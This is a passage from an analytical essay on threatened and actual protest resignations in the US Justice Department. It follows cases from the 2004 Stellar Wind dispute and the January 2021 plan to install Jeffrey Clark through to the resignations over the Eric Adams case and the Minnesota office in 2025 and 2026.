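Comey emailed his colleagues at 9:27 a.m. that he did not know whether he or the president could "see a way out." By then Bush was talking to Mueller. According to his notes, Mueller told Bush he was considering resigning if he had to keep the FBI in the program without the attorney general's agreement. Bush said he did not want him to resign and asked what would resolve Mueller's concerns. He then told Mueller to meet with Comey and others so that the FBI could take part "as appropriate under the law."

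Mueller's was the only explicit threat to resign that the official record shows reaching Bush, who heard it first from Comey and then from Mueller. Comey and Goldsmith never sent the resignation letters they drafted, and Levin's went no further than Comey. The Washington Times (2007) reported after Comey's testimony that Ashcroft and Mueller had both threatened to resign, but the only evidence for Ashcroft is that his chief of staff thought he was likely to resign.

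Bush seems to have understood that losing Mueller was not the only risk. In his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), he recalls realizing that a mass resignation was coming in the middle of a war. He writes that he did not want to repeat the Saturday Night Massacre and worried that the walkout would expose the program in the press. Bush had reason to tell the story in a way that made him look prudent, but his account agrees with what Comey and Mueller recorded at the time.

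The number of people who would have resigned is uncertain. The Inspectors General write that "several" senior officials considered it, while some press accounts put the number as high as 30. In written answers to the Senate, Comey named eight people besides himself who he believed were ready to resign: Goldsmith, Philbin, Mueller, Levin, Baker, Ayres, his own chief of staff and Ashcroft's deputy chief of staff. Baker had decided to stay, but the FBI's general counsel told the investigators that she too was prepared to resign. Counting Comey and Ashcroft, that makes about ten. Comey also thought that much of his staff would have followed him, so 30 is possible. But only a few officials in the department knew about Stellar Wind, so most of those staff members would have had to resign out of loyalty to Comey, over a dispute that nobody could explain to them.

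### The five days before Bush gave way

On March 12, Comey could have ordered the FBI to stop cooperating with the NSA, but he chose not to, so the FBI never withdrew. Goldsmith wrote him a one-page memorandum explaining that continued cooperation was lawful because Bush's finding that the program was legal bound the whole executive branch. Comey was prepared to resign over the program, but he did not obstruct the president's orders while in office.

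Lawyers from the department, the FBI, the NSA and the CIA reviewed the program over the weekend. On March 16 Comey wrote to Gonzales that the department still could not find a legal basis for some of the activities and that those activities should stop immediately. Card complained that Comey had put this in writing. Gonzales telephoned Comey to ask him not to get too worked up about the reply he was about to receive. In that reply, sent the same evening, Gonzales wrote that Bush had already decided the legal question for the executive branch.

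Bush gave way the next day. He signed the changes on March 19, and they took effect at midnight on March 26. By then the disputed collection had continued without the department's approval for about two weeks, slightly less than the three weeks mentioned in ABA Journal's *Former and Future AGs Clashed on Wiretaps*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Comey, Mueller and the showdown at John Ashcroft's hospital bed* (2017), the officials dropped their plans to resign because Bush agreed to listen and restructure the program. But early in the week after March 12, Goldsmith was still undecided about resigning.

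### Did the threat cause the change?

The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the prospect of mass resignations "appears to have been a significant factor" in Bush's decision. Its main evidence is a telephone call on the afternoon of March 16, in which Gonzales, who had to advise Bush on what to do, asked Mueller whether he would resign if Bush went ahead with the disputed activities. Mueller said he would have to give it "serious consideration." Gonzales first told the investigators that he could not say whether the threat had influenced Bush. After reading a draft of the report, he denied that it was the reason for the decision but, citing executive privilege, would not say what the reason was.

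Hearing the legal argument directly does not seem to have persuaded Bush. He was still asking for time when Comey made the case to him on March 12. Four days later his lawyer asked Mueller about resignation, which he would hardly have needed to do if Bush had accepted the department's view of the law.

The FBI's threatened withdrawal is a stronger rival explanation. The NSA passed its leads to the FBI for investigation, so the program would have been much less useful without it. Mueller's letter threatened both the withdrawal and his own resignation, which makes their effects hard to separate. But Cheney and Card heard on March 9 that the FBI might pull out, and Bush renewed the program two days later anyway. Bush himself first learned on March 12 that his FBI director was about to leave. Comey's decision that day to keep the FBI in the program also made a withdrawal less likely, though the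 White House may not have known about it. The threatened resignations were therefore probably the more important pressure, but Mueller's mattered more than the others because he ran an agency that the program depended on.

The surveillance court may have added to the pressure. Its presiding judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, learned on March 14 that the renewal lacked the attorney general's certification. She intended to bar any application that drew on Stellar Wind, even indirectly. According to a Justice Department memorandum, this would have "virtually crippled" the government's applications in terrorism cases. Gonzales met with her on March 18, a day after Bush's decision, and it is not clear how much he knew before then.

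The disputed collection might have ended without any threat. Card told Mueller on March 11, the day before Bush's private talks with Comey and Mueller, that the program would stop on May 6 if Congress had not acted. If that was true, the threat brought the end forward by about six weeks. Goldsmith had reason to doubt it. White House officials had told him several times that they would shut the program down if the department found no legal support for it, but they had renewed it instead.

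### What changed in the program, and what did not

The changes restricted the program in practice. A former FBI unit chief told the investigators that the NSA took the narrower limits very seriously and rejected FBI requests that fell outside them. Ashcroft, back at work, certified the next renewal on May 5. The following day, Goldsmith signed a 108-page opinion based on Congress's authorization of force. It kept as a fallback the argument that FISA was unconstitutional if it stopped the president from monitoring an enemy in wartime.

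On July 14, 2004, Kollar-Kotelly allowed the NSA to collect email metadata in bulk under a court order. The government had acknowledged in its application that the overwhelming majority of the communications would be unrelated to its targets. If the leaked NSA draft is right about what the dispute concerned, the collection that nearly led the Justice Department's top officials to resign stopped for less than four months. It resumed with new limits. The government proposed to give access to only ten analysts, who needed reasonable suspicion that an address was linked to terrorism before they searched for its contacts. The government brought the collection of telephone metadata under court orders in 2006, and the last of Bush's authorizations expired in February 2007.

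The public played no part in this, and the Justice Department officials were not trying to inform it. Goldsmith recalled great concern that a wave of resignations would "spark a panic" that might expose the program. That danger also gave Bush a reason to keep the officials. The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005, and Comey gave the first eyewitness account of the hospital visit in May 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel told of a sickbed face-off*. Goldsmith had left the government in the summer of 2004 and Comey in 2005.

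In 2008 Congress changed FISA to let the government intercept, inside the United States, the communications of foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, as long as gathering foreign intelligence was a significant purpose. The Inspectors General note that this authority was broader than the surveillance Bush had acknowledged, which covered only international communications linked to al-Qaeda and its allies. The officials who threatened to resign had objected to surveillance without a legal basis, and the government eventually obtained a legal basis and expanded its surveillance. In his memoir *The Terror Presidency* (2007), Goldsmith faulted the administration for acting alone when it could have asked Congress for the powers it wanted.

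## The record of January 2021: the plan to replace the acting attorney general

On the evening of Sunday, January 3, 2021, Donald Trump met with his senior lawyers in the Oval Office to decide whether to replace Jeffrey Rosen, the acting attorney general, with Jeffrey Clark. Trump had lost the November election and had 17 days left in office, and Congress would count the electoral votes that Wednesday. Clark wanted the Justice Department to tell state legislatures that it had serious concerns about the election results. Rosen's colleagues told Trump that they would resign if he appointed Clark, and that the rest of the department's leadership would follow. After nearly three hours, Trump decided to keep Rosen.

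In 2004, only Mueller's threat to resign is known to have reached President Bush. In January 2021, several officials told President Trump in person that they would resign, and they could also speak for colleagues they had consulted that afternoon.

The two parties on the Senate Judiciary Committee published rival accounts on October 7, 2021. The Democratic majority staff's *Subverting Justice* runs to 394 pages, according to Axios' *Senate panel releases most detailed report yet on Trump's DOJ pressure campaign* (2021). The Republican minority staff replied with *In Their Own Words* (2021). Both rely largely on interviews with the same three men: Rosen, his deputy Richard Donoghue, and Byung Jin Pak, the U.S. attorney in Atlanta. In June 2022 the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol publicly questioned Rosen, Donoghue, and Steven Engel, the head of the Office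 of Legal Counsel. Clark declined a voluntary interview with the Senate committee, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, and later invoked his right to silence before the House committee. Most of the evidence about the meeting therefore comes from people who opposed him.

### Clark's letter to Georgia

Clark was an environmental lawyer whom the Senate had confirmed in 2018 to lead the department's environment division. Since September 2020 he had also been acting head of the Civil Division. Neither job involved investigating elections, but his Senate confirmation made him eligible to become acting attorney general under the Vacancies Act. Scott Perry, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, introduced him to Trump, according to Good Morning America's *Senate report describes Trump, allies' efforts to use DOJ*. Clark then met the president in December without telling his superiors.

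By then the department had rejected Trump's main claim. William Barr, attorney general until December 23, had announced at the start of the month that the department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. Trump kept pressing Barr's successor, Rosen, who told him by telephone on December 27 that the department could not simply change the outcome of an election. According to Donoghue's notes of the call, Trump answered that he only wanted the officials to call the election corrupt and leave the rest to him and his allies in Congress. He also mentioned that people were urging him to put Clark in charge. Donoghue replied that Trump could have whatever leaders he wanted, but that new leaders would not change the department's position.

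The next day Clark sent Rosen and Donoghue a draft letter to Georgia's governor and legislative leaders, with signature lines for all three men. It stated that the department had identified "significant concerns" that might have affected the outcome in several states, including Georgia. It recommended that the legislature meet in special session to examine the election and consider appointing different electors. Clark argued that the legislature could convene itself if the governor would not call a session. Donoghue replied a little over an hour later that there was "no chance" he would sign the letter.

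The department had identified no such concerns, so the letter's central claim was false. Clark meant to send similar letters to other states. King (2021) reported in *Inside ex-DOJ environment chief's Trump election maneuvering* that Clark also pushed his superiors to announce publicly that they were investigating the election. Donoghue testified that Clark told Trump that, as acting attorney general, he would send the letters, make the announcement, and conduct what he called real investigations.

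The letter mattered because the Justice Department would have been endorsing the claim of fraud, even though the letter would not have forced a legislature to act. State legislators who wanted to replace Biden's electors could have cited it, and so could members of Congress who planned to object to the count on January 6.

### Rosen refuses a bargain

At the end of December Clark told Rosen that Trump had asked him whether he would take over the department. On January 2 Clark offered to turn the job down if Rosen signed the letter. Rosen refused, although signing would have let him keep his post.

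Rosen told the House committee that he would have been content for Donoghue to replace him, and Senate Judiciary Committee minority staff note that Trump had considered Donoghue for the job when Barr left. The officials objected to what Clark would do with the department, so Trump could avoid their resignations by not appointing him. To avoid resignations in 2004, Bush had to change a program that was already running.

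On Sunday afternoon Clark told Rosen that he had accepted the president's offer and would replace him that day. Rosen answered that he would not let a subordinate fire him. White House call records from that afternoon already listed Clark as acting attorney general, according to the House committee. Rosen arranged to see Trump at 6:15 p.m. and asked Engel to come.

### The conference call

Rosen and Donoghue had told hardly anyone in the department about Clark's dealings with Trump. They now had only a few hours to find out who would support them. Patrick Hovakimian, Rosen's chief of staff, set up a conference call with the assistant attorneys general, who lead the divisions. Donoghue explained what was happening and asked what they would do if Trump replaced Rosen with Clark. Some could not join at such short notice, but Donoghue testified that those who did said without hesitation that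 they would resign.

In 2004, nobody seems to have counted how many officials would resign. After the call, Donoghue could tell Trump what people outside the room had promised to do. Each division head also learned from the call that he would not be leaving alone, which matters a good deal in the research on who joins such efforts.

Hovakimian also drafted an email to send if Trump went ahead. In it, he wrote that Trump had removed Rosen, who had "repeatedly refused" the president's instructions to use the department's law enforcement powers "for improper ends," and that he and Donoghue were resigning, effective immediately (Hovakimian, 2021). He addressed the email to the heads of the department's components, the leaders of a committee that represents the U.S. attorneys, and staff in the department's top two offices, so people across the country would have learned why the department's leaders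 had left.

Hovakimian did not ask anyone else to resign in the draft. He wrote that the decision was "highly individual" and depended on personal and family circumstances. He also passed on a message from Rosen, who said he knew they would act in the interests of the United States, whatever they decided. A walkout by the whole leadership would therefore have depended on each division head keeping the promise he had made that afternoon.

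Trump never saw the draft, so it cannot have influenced him, but it is good evidence that Donoghue and Hovakimian were not bluffing. Hovakimian wrote it before he knew how the meeting would end, which makes it more reliable on this point than the officials' testimony months later, when they had reason to be proud of the outcome.

### In the Oval Office

Trump, Clark, Rosen, Donoghue and Engel met with three White House lawyers: White House counsel Pat Cipollone; his deputy Patrick Philbin, who had been one of the objectors in 2004; and Eric Herschmann. According to Rosen, Trump began by saying that Rosen was not going to do anything to overturn the election. Rosen agreed and said that the facts and the law did not allow it.

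Much of the argument was about whether Clark could do the job. Donoghue told Trump that Clark's plans were "impossible" and "absurd," Breuninger (2022) reported from the House hearing. Donoghue pointed out that Clark had never tried a criminal case. When Clark mentioned his experience with complicated environmental lawsuits, Donoghue told him to go back to his office and wait for an oil spill. When a congressman later asked whether anyone at the meeting had supported Clark, Donoghue answered, "No one," according to *Jan. 6 CMTE Shows Trump's Pressure On DOJ* (2022), CNN's transcript of the hearing.

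Trump asked what he had to lose by making the change. Donoghue said Trump would hurt the country, the department and himself. Trump later asked what Donoghue would do if he appointed Clark, and Donoghue said he would resign at once. Trump then turned to Engel, apparently expecting him to stay. Engel had served under four attorneys general in the administration, two of them acting, and told Trump he would leave too.

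Donoghue added that losing the two of them would not matter much by itself, but that all the assistant attorneys general would leave within hours. U.S. attorneys might follow, he said, and Trump could face "hundreds and hundreds of resignations" (Washington Examiner, *Jan. 6 hearings enter fifth day with focus on Justice Department*, 2022). ABA Journal's *Justice Department lawyers threatened mass resignations if Trump appointed loyalist* gives a similar account. Donoghue had asked only the division heads, so the larger figure was a plausible guess that Trump could not check that evening.

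Cipollone called Clark's letter a "murder-suicide pact" and also threatened to quit. He worked in the White House, so Trump could not treat the threat as a quarrel within the Justice Department.

Engel also said that Clark would be "leading a graveyard," a remark that Donoghue thought "clearly had an impact on the president." He predicted that nobody would pay attention to the letter's contents, and that people would notice only that Trump had gone through two attorneys general in two weeks before he found an environmental lawyer willing to sign it.

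Mass resignations would have made it harder for Clark to investigate the election, because he needed a working department, and prosecutors and agents would have been hard to direct without their usual supervisors. The resignations would not have stopped him from sending the letter, which he could have signed that night as acting attorney general. But they would have damaged its credibility, because every news report about the letter would also have mentioned that the department's leaders had quit rather than send it.

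Trump told Clark that he would not appoint him. By Donoghue's account, Trump thanked Clark for being willing to take the job but said everyone else would resign and Clark would get nothing done in the few weeks left. Clark urged him to reconsider, and Trump refused again.

Donoghue and his colleagues did not protect Pak, who had found no evidence to support Trump's claims about fraud in Atlanta. Trump was angry with him and wanted him gone. Pak was already planning to leave and resigned the next day. Trump passed over Pak's deputy and gave the post to Bobby Christine, a U.S. attorney from elsewhere in Georgia. Nobody seems to have threatened to resign over this. Pak later testified that Christine was ethical and capable, and Christine did not endorse the fraud claims either.

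### Who would sign the surveillance requests

John Demers, the head of the National Security Division, spent part of that day trying to work out who would sign requests for foreign intelligence surveillance if he and other leading officials resigned, according to a Wall Street Journal interview reproduced by Election Law Blog. He thought there was "a real chance" that it would be his last day in the department. It was the only time in his three years in the post that he considered resigning, according to Political Wire's *Justice Official Nearly Quit Over Trump Election Pressure* (2021).

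Under FISA, the attorney general, an acting attorney general, or the deputy attorney general must approve each application to the surveillance court. The attorney general can also authorize the head of the National Security Division to do it. If Trump had removed Rosen, and Donoghue and Demers had then resigned, only Clark would have been left to approve applications.

The work would not necessarily have stopped. A similar worry arose when Trump fired Sally Yates in 2017, after The New York Times reported that nobody else in the department could sign surveillance applications. Lawfare explained that this was wrong because her replacement could sign them as acting attorney general. Clark could have done the same, but he would have been new to the work and without the usual senior advisers.

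Donoghue seems to have recognized the danger. He testified that during the conference call he asked Demers to stay whatever happened, because national security was too important to disrupt. If Demers had agreed, the walkout would have been slightly smaller than the one Donoghue described to Trump, but it would also have done less harm to work unrelated to the election.

Mass resignations would have delayed surveillance applications. Clark's plan did not depend on those applications, so the delays would have hurt the country without doing much to stop him. This kind of harm makes a group threat to resign harder to carry out, because conscientious officials are reluctant to cause it, and a president who knows this may doubt that they will leave. Nixon had appealed to the same reluctance in 1973, when he asked Richardson to stay because of the crisis in the Middle East.

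### Did the threat cause Trump's decision?

Dick Durbin, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, summed up the majority's view in a statement published by the committee, saying that the country had been "a half-step away" from a constitutional crisis. In its account of the majority report, Michigan Public (2021) wrote that it took threats of mass resignations to make Trump back down.

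Senate Judiciary Committee minority staff give a different account, in which Trump listened to his advisers for more than two hours and followed their recommendations. They stress that he twice rejected Clark's letter and twice rejected firing Rosen. They note that Clark had described the plan to Rosen as "my ideas," and that Donoghue did not think Trump's instructions involved anything illegal. Their summary of the evidence does not mention the officials' threats to resign.

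The two refusals are weaker evidence for the minority's view than they seem, because Trump had heard the threats to resign before either one. By the minority's own account, he first refused at the end of the January 3 meeting and refused again when Clark tried to change his mind. Good Morning America also reported that he gave way only near the end.

A telephone call on December 30 is better evidence for the minority. Trump had been interested in a lawsuit asking the Supreme Court to throw out the results in six states. Rosen told him it was a bad idea and that the department could not file it, and Trump accepted this without argument. Evidently, Trump could be talked out of at least some plans without a threat of resignation.

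But advice alone had not worked in Clark's case. Rosen and Donoghue had spent a week refusing to support the fraud claims and had rejected the letter as soon as they saw it. Clark still believed on January 3 that he had the job, and White House call records suggest that the staff there did too. Trump already knew his Justice Department leaders' view of the election before the meeting, and what he learned there was mainly how many people would resign.

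Trump also heard Cipollone and Engel attack the letter, and he could see that nobody in the room supported Clark. A president might retreat from that much opposition even if everyone promised to stay. But the reason Trump reportedly gave Clark was that everyone would resign, so Clark would get nothing done. This account comes from Donoghue, who had an interest in believing that the threat had worked, but no other participant has contradicted it and it fits the rest of the testimony.

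The threat was stronger because Trump had less than three weeks left in office. A president with two years left might have accepted the resignations and spent a few months rebuilding the department. But the letter would have been of little use to Trump after January 6, so even a few days of confusion could have ruined the plan. The officials were also giving up less, since most political appointees expected to leave on January 20 anyway, and this gave Trump little cause to doubt that they would resign.

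The majority's explanation is therefore more convincing, and the threat of resignations was probably the main reason Clark did not become acting attorney general. The minority is right that Trump made the decision himself after hearing his advisers out. But saying that he simply followed their advice is misleading, because they had told him they would resign if he appointed Clark.

The threat of resignations protected only the Justice Department. Rosen remained in charge of the department until Trump left office, and the letter never went out. But the day before the meeting, Trump had called Georgia's secretary of state and asked him to find enough votes to reverse the result there, and after the meeting he kept pressing Vice President Mike Pence to reject Biden's electors.

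### Immunity for the president

In August 2023 a federal grand jury indicted Trump for trying to overturn the election, alleging among other things that he had threatened to replace Rosen with Clark to pressure Rosen into sending the letter. Trump argued that he was immune from prosecution, and the Supreme Court ruled on that claim in *Trump v. United States* on July 1, 2024.

The Court held by six votes to three that a former president has absolute immunity for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump's dealings with the Justice Department fell within those exclusive powers, because investigating and prosecuting crimes belongs to the executive branch, a president may discuss such matters with his attorney general, and Congress cannot restrict his power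 to remove that official. Prosecutors had alleged that the investigations Trump wanted were shams, but Roberts wrote that an improper purpose did not take the matter outside the president's exclusive authority.

The immunity expressly covers the threatened removal. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that a president's power to remove an attorney general does not settle whether he may commit a crime in doing so. Special counsel Jack Smith left the Justice Department allegations out of a revised indictment that August. He dropped the whole case after Trump won the November election.

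If the same dispute arose today, the president's lawyers could no longer warn him that he might be prosecuted for replacing an attorney general to get such a letter sent. They could still warn him that officials would resign and that the public would react badly. The ruling makes a group threat to resign more important because it removes one of the other reasons for a president to hold back. It does not give the same immunity to the person who takes the vacant post.

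### What happened to Clark

Clark was the compliant successor in this case, and how he has been treated since may influence the next person a president asks to take such a post. A Georgia grand jury indicted him along with Trump in 2023, and the District of Columbia's disciplinary counsel charged him with attempting to act dishonestly as a lawyer. A hearing committee recommended suspending his license for two years. In July 2025 the District's Board on Professional Responsibility recommended disbarment instead, leaving the final decision to the District's highest court.

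After Trump returned to office in 2025, Clark rejoined the government as acting head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. That November, Trump pardoned him and dozens of others for their efforts to overturn the 2020 election result. The pardon could not affect the charges in Georgia, but a new prosecutor there dropped the case later that month. The pardon also could not end the disciplinary case, because that is not a criminal prosecution.

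The Justice Department has since tried to end that case too. On May 13, 2026, it sued the District's disciplinary office over the office's attempts to penalize federal officials, as De Haan (2026) reported in *DOJ Sues DC Bar for Disciplining Officials, Cites Ed Martin Charges*. Attorneys general in 20 states objected to this "unprecedented effort" and warned that it would put federal lawyers beyond the reach of local disciplinary authorities, according to Law360's *AGs Say DOJ Suit Would 'Upend' Atty Discipline System*. Cummings (2026), in *Blanche Is Targeting the D.C. Bar to Remove Ethical Guardrails*, treats the lawsuit as part of a wider campaign to disable the D.C. Bar.

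A related case shows that the courts may resist. Ed Martin, a former interim U.S. attorney in Washington, faces discipline for telling Georgetown's law school in a letter that his office would not hire its students while it taught diversity, equity and inclusion. He tried to move the case to federal court with the department's support, but Judge Christopher Cooper sent it back to the local board on November 24, 2026, according to Raw Story's *MAGA ex-prosecutor's bid to evade bar charges blows up* (2026). Cooper decided only where the case belongs. He called Martin's worries about local interference with federal prosecutors "well taken" and said he would urge the board to consider Martin's immunity claim as early as possible.

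Professional discipline matters here because a president who wants to replace a lawyer usually needs another lawyer to take the job. He can pardon that person for a federal crime but cannot restore a law license. If the department succeeds in shielding its lawyers from local discipline, future presidents will probably find it easier to recruit someone like Clark.

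## Protest resignations from 2017 to 2026: counts and cases

The officials who confronted Bush in 2004 and Trump in 2021 objected before the president had made a final decision, and most of them kept their jobs. Since 2017, many more officials have resigned in protest, usually after a superior had already decided, and most of the orders they objected to went ahead.

### Two counts of protest resignations

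Kathleen Clark, the law professor who distinguished resignations from threats to resign, also counted the protest resignations of Trump's first term. She included any resignation with some indication that the official disagreed with something Trump had said or his administration had done. She began with published lists of departures and read the news coverage, then searched Google and Twitter for people who resigned after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In her article, published later that year, she puts the total at "more than a hundred," and her breakdown adds up to 142.

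Only 55 of the 142 people who resigned in protest had full-time government jobs: 21 civil servants, 7 Obama appointees and 27 Trump appointees. The other 87 held part-time positions, mostly on advisory boards, and Obama or his appointees had chosen 59 of them. A part-time adviser gives up much less by resigning than a career prosecutor does, and a president may be glad to see his predecessor's advisers go. Six of the 20 members of the advisory council on HIV/AIDS resigned in June 2017, and Trump fired the rest six months later.

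Many people resigned in groups. After Trump's remarks about the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in August 2017, 12 members of his manufacturing council left, along with all 17 members of the arts and humanities committee and 8 of the 28 members of a council on infrastructure. Ten of the 12 members of the national parks advisory board resigned in January 2018 because the Interior Department would not meet with them. After January 6, 23 Trump appointees resigned, including two cabinet secretaries and ten White House employees. Clark gives no total for group resignations, but these groups add up to 76 people, just over half of her count. Some of the 76 decided separately, so the number who coordinated is smaller.

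The 23 resignations after January 6 came in the last two weeks of Trump's first term. Clark found only 27 full-time Trump appointees who resigned in protest during the whole term, so unless many of the 23 were part-timers, hardly any had done so before January 6.

The fullest count for Trump's second term is *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group that often criticizes Trump. The analysis is undated, but the latest events in it are from about spring 2025. Using resignation letters, news reports and other public information, CREW counted 72 officials who publicly resigned after superiors asked them to do something they believed was illegal or contrary to their oath of office. They came from 13 agencies, and at least 19 had worked at their agency for ten years or more.

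Twenty-one of the 72 resigned together on February 25, 2025, in a letter they all signed. They worked at the U.S. Digital Service, a technology unit that Trump had turned into the U.S. DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, and they refused to use their skills to compromise government systems or expose Americans' data. Without them, CREW still found 51 people in a few months, using a narrower definition than Clark, who found 55 full-time officials in four years. Protest resignations had probably become much more common, though the two counts relied on different searches and nobody has checked them against each other.

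CREW calls this level of protest "without known precedent." This claim is hard to establish because Clark knew of no comparable list for any earlier administration. Weisband and Franck's count of 34 protesters between 1900 and 1970 is not comparable either, because it includes only senior full-time officials. CREW also acknowledges that the 72 may be a fraction of the people the administration pushed out, and some of its cases are hard to classify. For example, one veteran prosecutor refused to open a criminal investigation into environmental grants without enough evidence, and wrote in her resignation letter that her superiors had then asked her to resign.

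The resignations mostly did not stop the policies. According to CREW, two acting heads of the Internal Revenue Service resigned in protest over plans to share undocumented residents' tax data with immigration officials. The government signed a data-sharing agreement in April 2025 anyway.

Total departures are far higher than either count. OPB's *How the Trump administration erased centuries of Justice Department experience* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 6,400 employees had left the Justice Department, which had about 108,000 employees at the end of 2025. WJXT (2026) reports that more than 3,300 of the department's attorneys left between January 2025 and February 2026, and that it hired about 800. The department says it hired thousands of career attorneys over roughly the same period. Most of the people who left gave no public reason. Some retired, some took better jobs, and the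 administration fired others, so adding them all to the protest counts would be a mistake.

### The Eric Adams case

In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Eric Adams, the Democratic mayor of New York, with bribery, fraud and soliciting illegal foreign campaign donations. He denied the charges. On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general and formerly one of Trump's defense lawyers, ordered the Manhattan office to drop the case. Bove wrote that he had decided this without assessing the evidence. He argued that the charges had come too close to the mayoral election and were keeping Adams from helping to fight illegal immigration and violent crime. He wanted a dismissal "without prejudice," which would let the Justice Department charge Adams again.

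Danielle Sassoon, a career prosecutor whom the Trump administration had chosen to run the Manhattan office, had been in the post for only a few weeks. She belonged to the conservative Federalist Society and had clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia. On February 12 she wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi that she could not ask a judge to dismiss the case for these reasons. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would not meet her or reconsider. Her letter was both a protest and a threat to resign, which she made alone.

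She also wrote that, at a meeting, Adams's lawyers had in effect offered his help with immigration enforcement in exchange for dropping the charges. The lawyers denied this. Talking Points Memo's *DOJ Enters The Darkest Period In Its Long History*, a commentary fiercely critical of Bove, highlights the letter's claims that he had stopped one of her prosecutors from taking notes and knew that her office was preparing to charge Adams with obstruction too.

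Bove accepted Sassoon's resignation the next day. He placed on leave at least two prosecutors who had worked on the case, and threatened them and Sassoon with internal investigations. In his view, her oath to the Constitution did not entitle her to override "the policies of a democratically elected President." He then moved the case to the department's Public Integrity Section in Washington, which prosecutes corrupt officials. The section's acting head, John Keller, resigned, as did Kevin Driscoll, the acting head of the Criminal Division, which oversees the section. Three more of the section's prosecutors then resigned.

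Hagan Scotten, the lead prosecutor in Manhattan and one of those Bove had put on leave, resigned on February 14. He wrote to Bove that he did not share some people's generally negative view of the new administration, but that no system of ordered liberty could allow the government to use criminal charges to influence an elected official. He refused to file the motion himself, though he expected Bove to find someone who was "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to do it.

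According to press accounts, Bove told the remaining lawyers in the Public Integrity Section that day to choose someone to sign the motion, and they discussed resigning together. Edward Sullivan, a veteran of the section, agreed to sign so that his colleagues would not lose their jobs. The motion went to the court that evening with the names of Sullivan, Bove and Antoinette Bacon, a supervisor in the Criminal Division. As with Bork in 1973, the prospect of an empty office persuaded the next lawyer to comply. Because Bove could sign the motion himself, even a walkout by the whole section might only have delayed it. The refusals that did occur delayed it by four days.

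A judge has to approve such a dismissal. Because the department and Adams both wanted it, Judge Dale Ho asked Paul Clement, a solicitor general under George W. Bush, for an independent view. On April 2 Ho dismissed the charges permanently. He explained that a court cannot force the government to prosecute, but that letting it revive the charges later would make the mayor's freedom seem to depend on his cooperation with immigration enforcement. "Everything here smacks of a bargain," he wrote. He also found no evidence that the Manhattan prosecutors had acted from improper motives.

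The resignations did not save the prosecution, though the administration did not get the dismissal it had asked for. The letters put the alleged bargain on the public record before Ho ruled, and they probably made him and Clement more suspicious of the motion. But Bove's order had openly linked the dismissal to immigration enforcement, and Ho might have ruled the same way if no one had resigned.

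The two sides fared very differently. According to CREW, three more Manhattan prosecutors resigned that spring after the department asked them to admit wrongdoing for refusing to drop the case, bringing the total to at least ten. A prosecutor who had resigned earlier claimed that anyone who signed the motion could expect a leadership post. In July the Senate confirmed Bove as a federal appeals judge.

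Unlike in Manhattan, where it used officials it already had, the administration brought in someone new in Virginia. Erik Siebert, the top federal prosecutor in northern Virginia, concluded that he could not seek the charges Trump wanted against Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Michigan Public reported that he left under pressure in September 2025. Within days, Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide, took over his office, and she soon obtained indictments of James and of James Comey, one of Trump's best-known critics. The administration had easily found a compliant successor, but in November a judge ruled her appointment invalid and threw out both cases.

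### The killing of Renee Good and the Minnesota office

On January 7, 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis during a large deportation campaign. Career prosecutors in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division offered to drop their other work to investigate the shooting. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the division, decided not to investigate. Within a week, six people, most of them supervisors, had resigned from the division's criminal section in response, according to Talking Points Memo's *Mass Resignations Rock DOJ in Wake of Fatal ICE Shooting*, which drew on reporting by CBS News.

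Six prosecutors in the Minnesota U.S. attorney's office resigned on January 13, including Joe Thompson, the second in command, who had led the huge fraud prosecutions that Trump often cited when he attacked the state. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *Joe Thompson, U.S. Attorney who prosecuted Minnesota fraud, resigns* (2026) that the office's three highest-ranking prosecutors were among the first to leave. Their boss, U.S. Attorney Daniel Rosen, had recently told the staff to "say nothing" about the investigation to the police or the press.

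Thompson wrote to colleagues that it had been an honor to serve and gave no reason for leaving. None of the other departure emails gave a reason, according to Sahan Journal. The evidence that these were protest resignations comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. They told The New York Times that Thompson had objected to excluding state investigators and to not treating the shooting as a civil rights matter, and that he was outraged by a demand to investigate Good's widow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise reported that the prosecutors left after senior officials told them to build a case against the widow. The Justice Department denied that the resignations had anything to do with the case, according to Ford (2026), in *Minnesota*.

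Several news organizations reported the same motive, and Stacey Young, who founded a group for former Justice Department employees, told CBS News that the Minnesota prosecutors had left because the administration asked them to violate their legal and ethical duties. Thompson, at least, probably resigned over the case. But he did not say so publicly, so he would not have met Weisband and Franck's requirement that a protest be attributable. Anonymous accounts are also a weaker public signal than Sassoon's letter, because the department can more easily deny the motive.

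Bondi said "Good riddance to the six who are gone" on Fox News, adding that she had fired them before they could use up their annual leave. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Turns to Military Lawyers as Minnesota Prosecutors Quit* reported that the departures raised questions about how the department would expand its investigations of public benefit fraud, as the administration wanted. CNN (2026) reported that the department borrowed prosecutors from other states and that the Pentagon sent dozens of military lawyers.

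This was not enough to keep the office running normally. On January 24, federal agents shot and killed a second person, Alex Pretti, and more prosecutors left. The office lost 14 attorneys in a month, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Another wave of departures in Minnesota's U.S. Attorney's Office*. Its criminal division, which often had at least 50 attorneys in earlier years, now had fewer than 20. More than 40 prosecutors had quit or retired since 2022, so the shortage had been building for a while.

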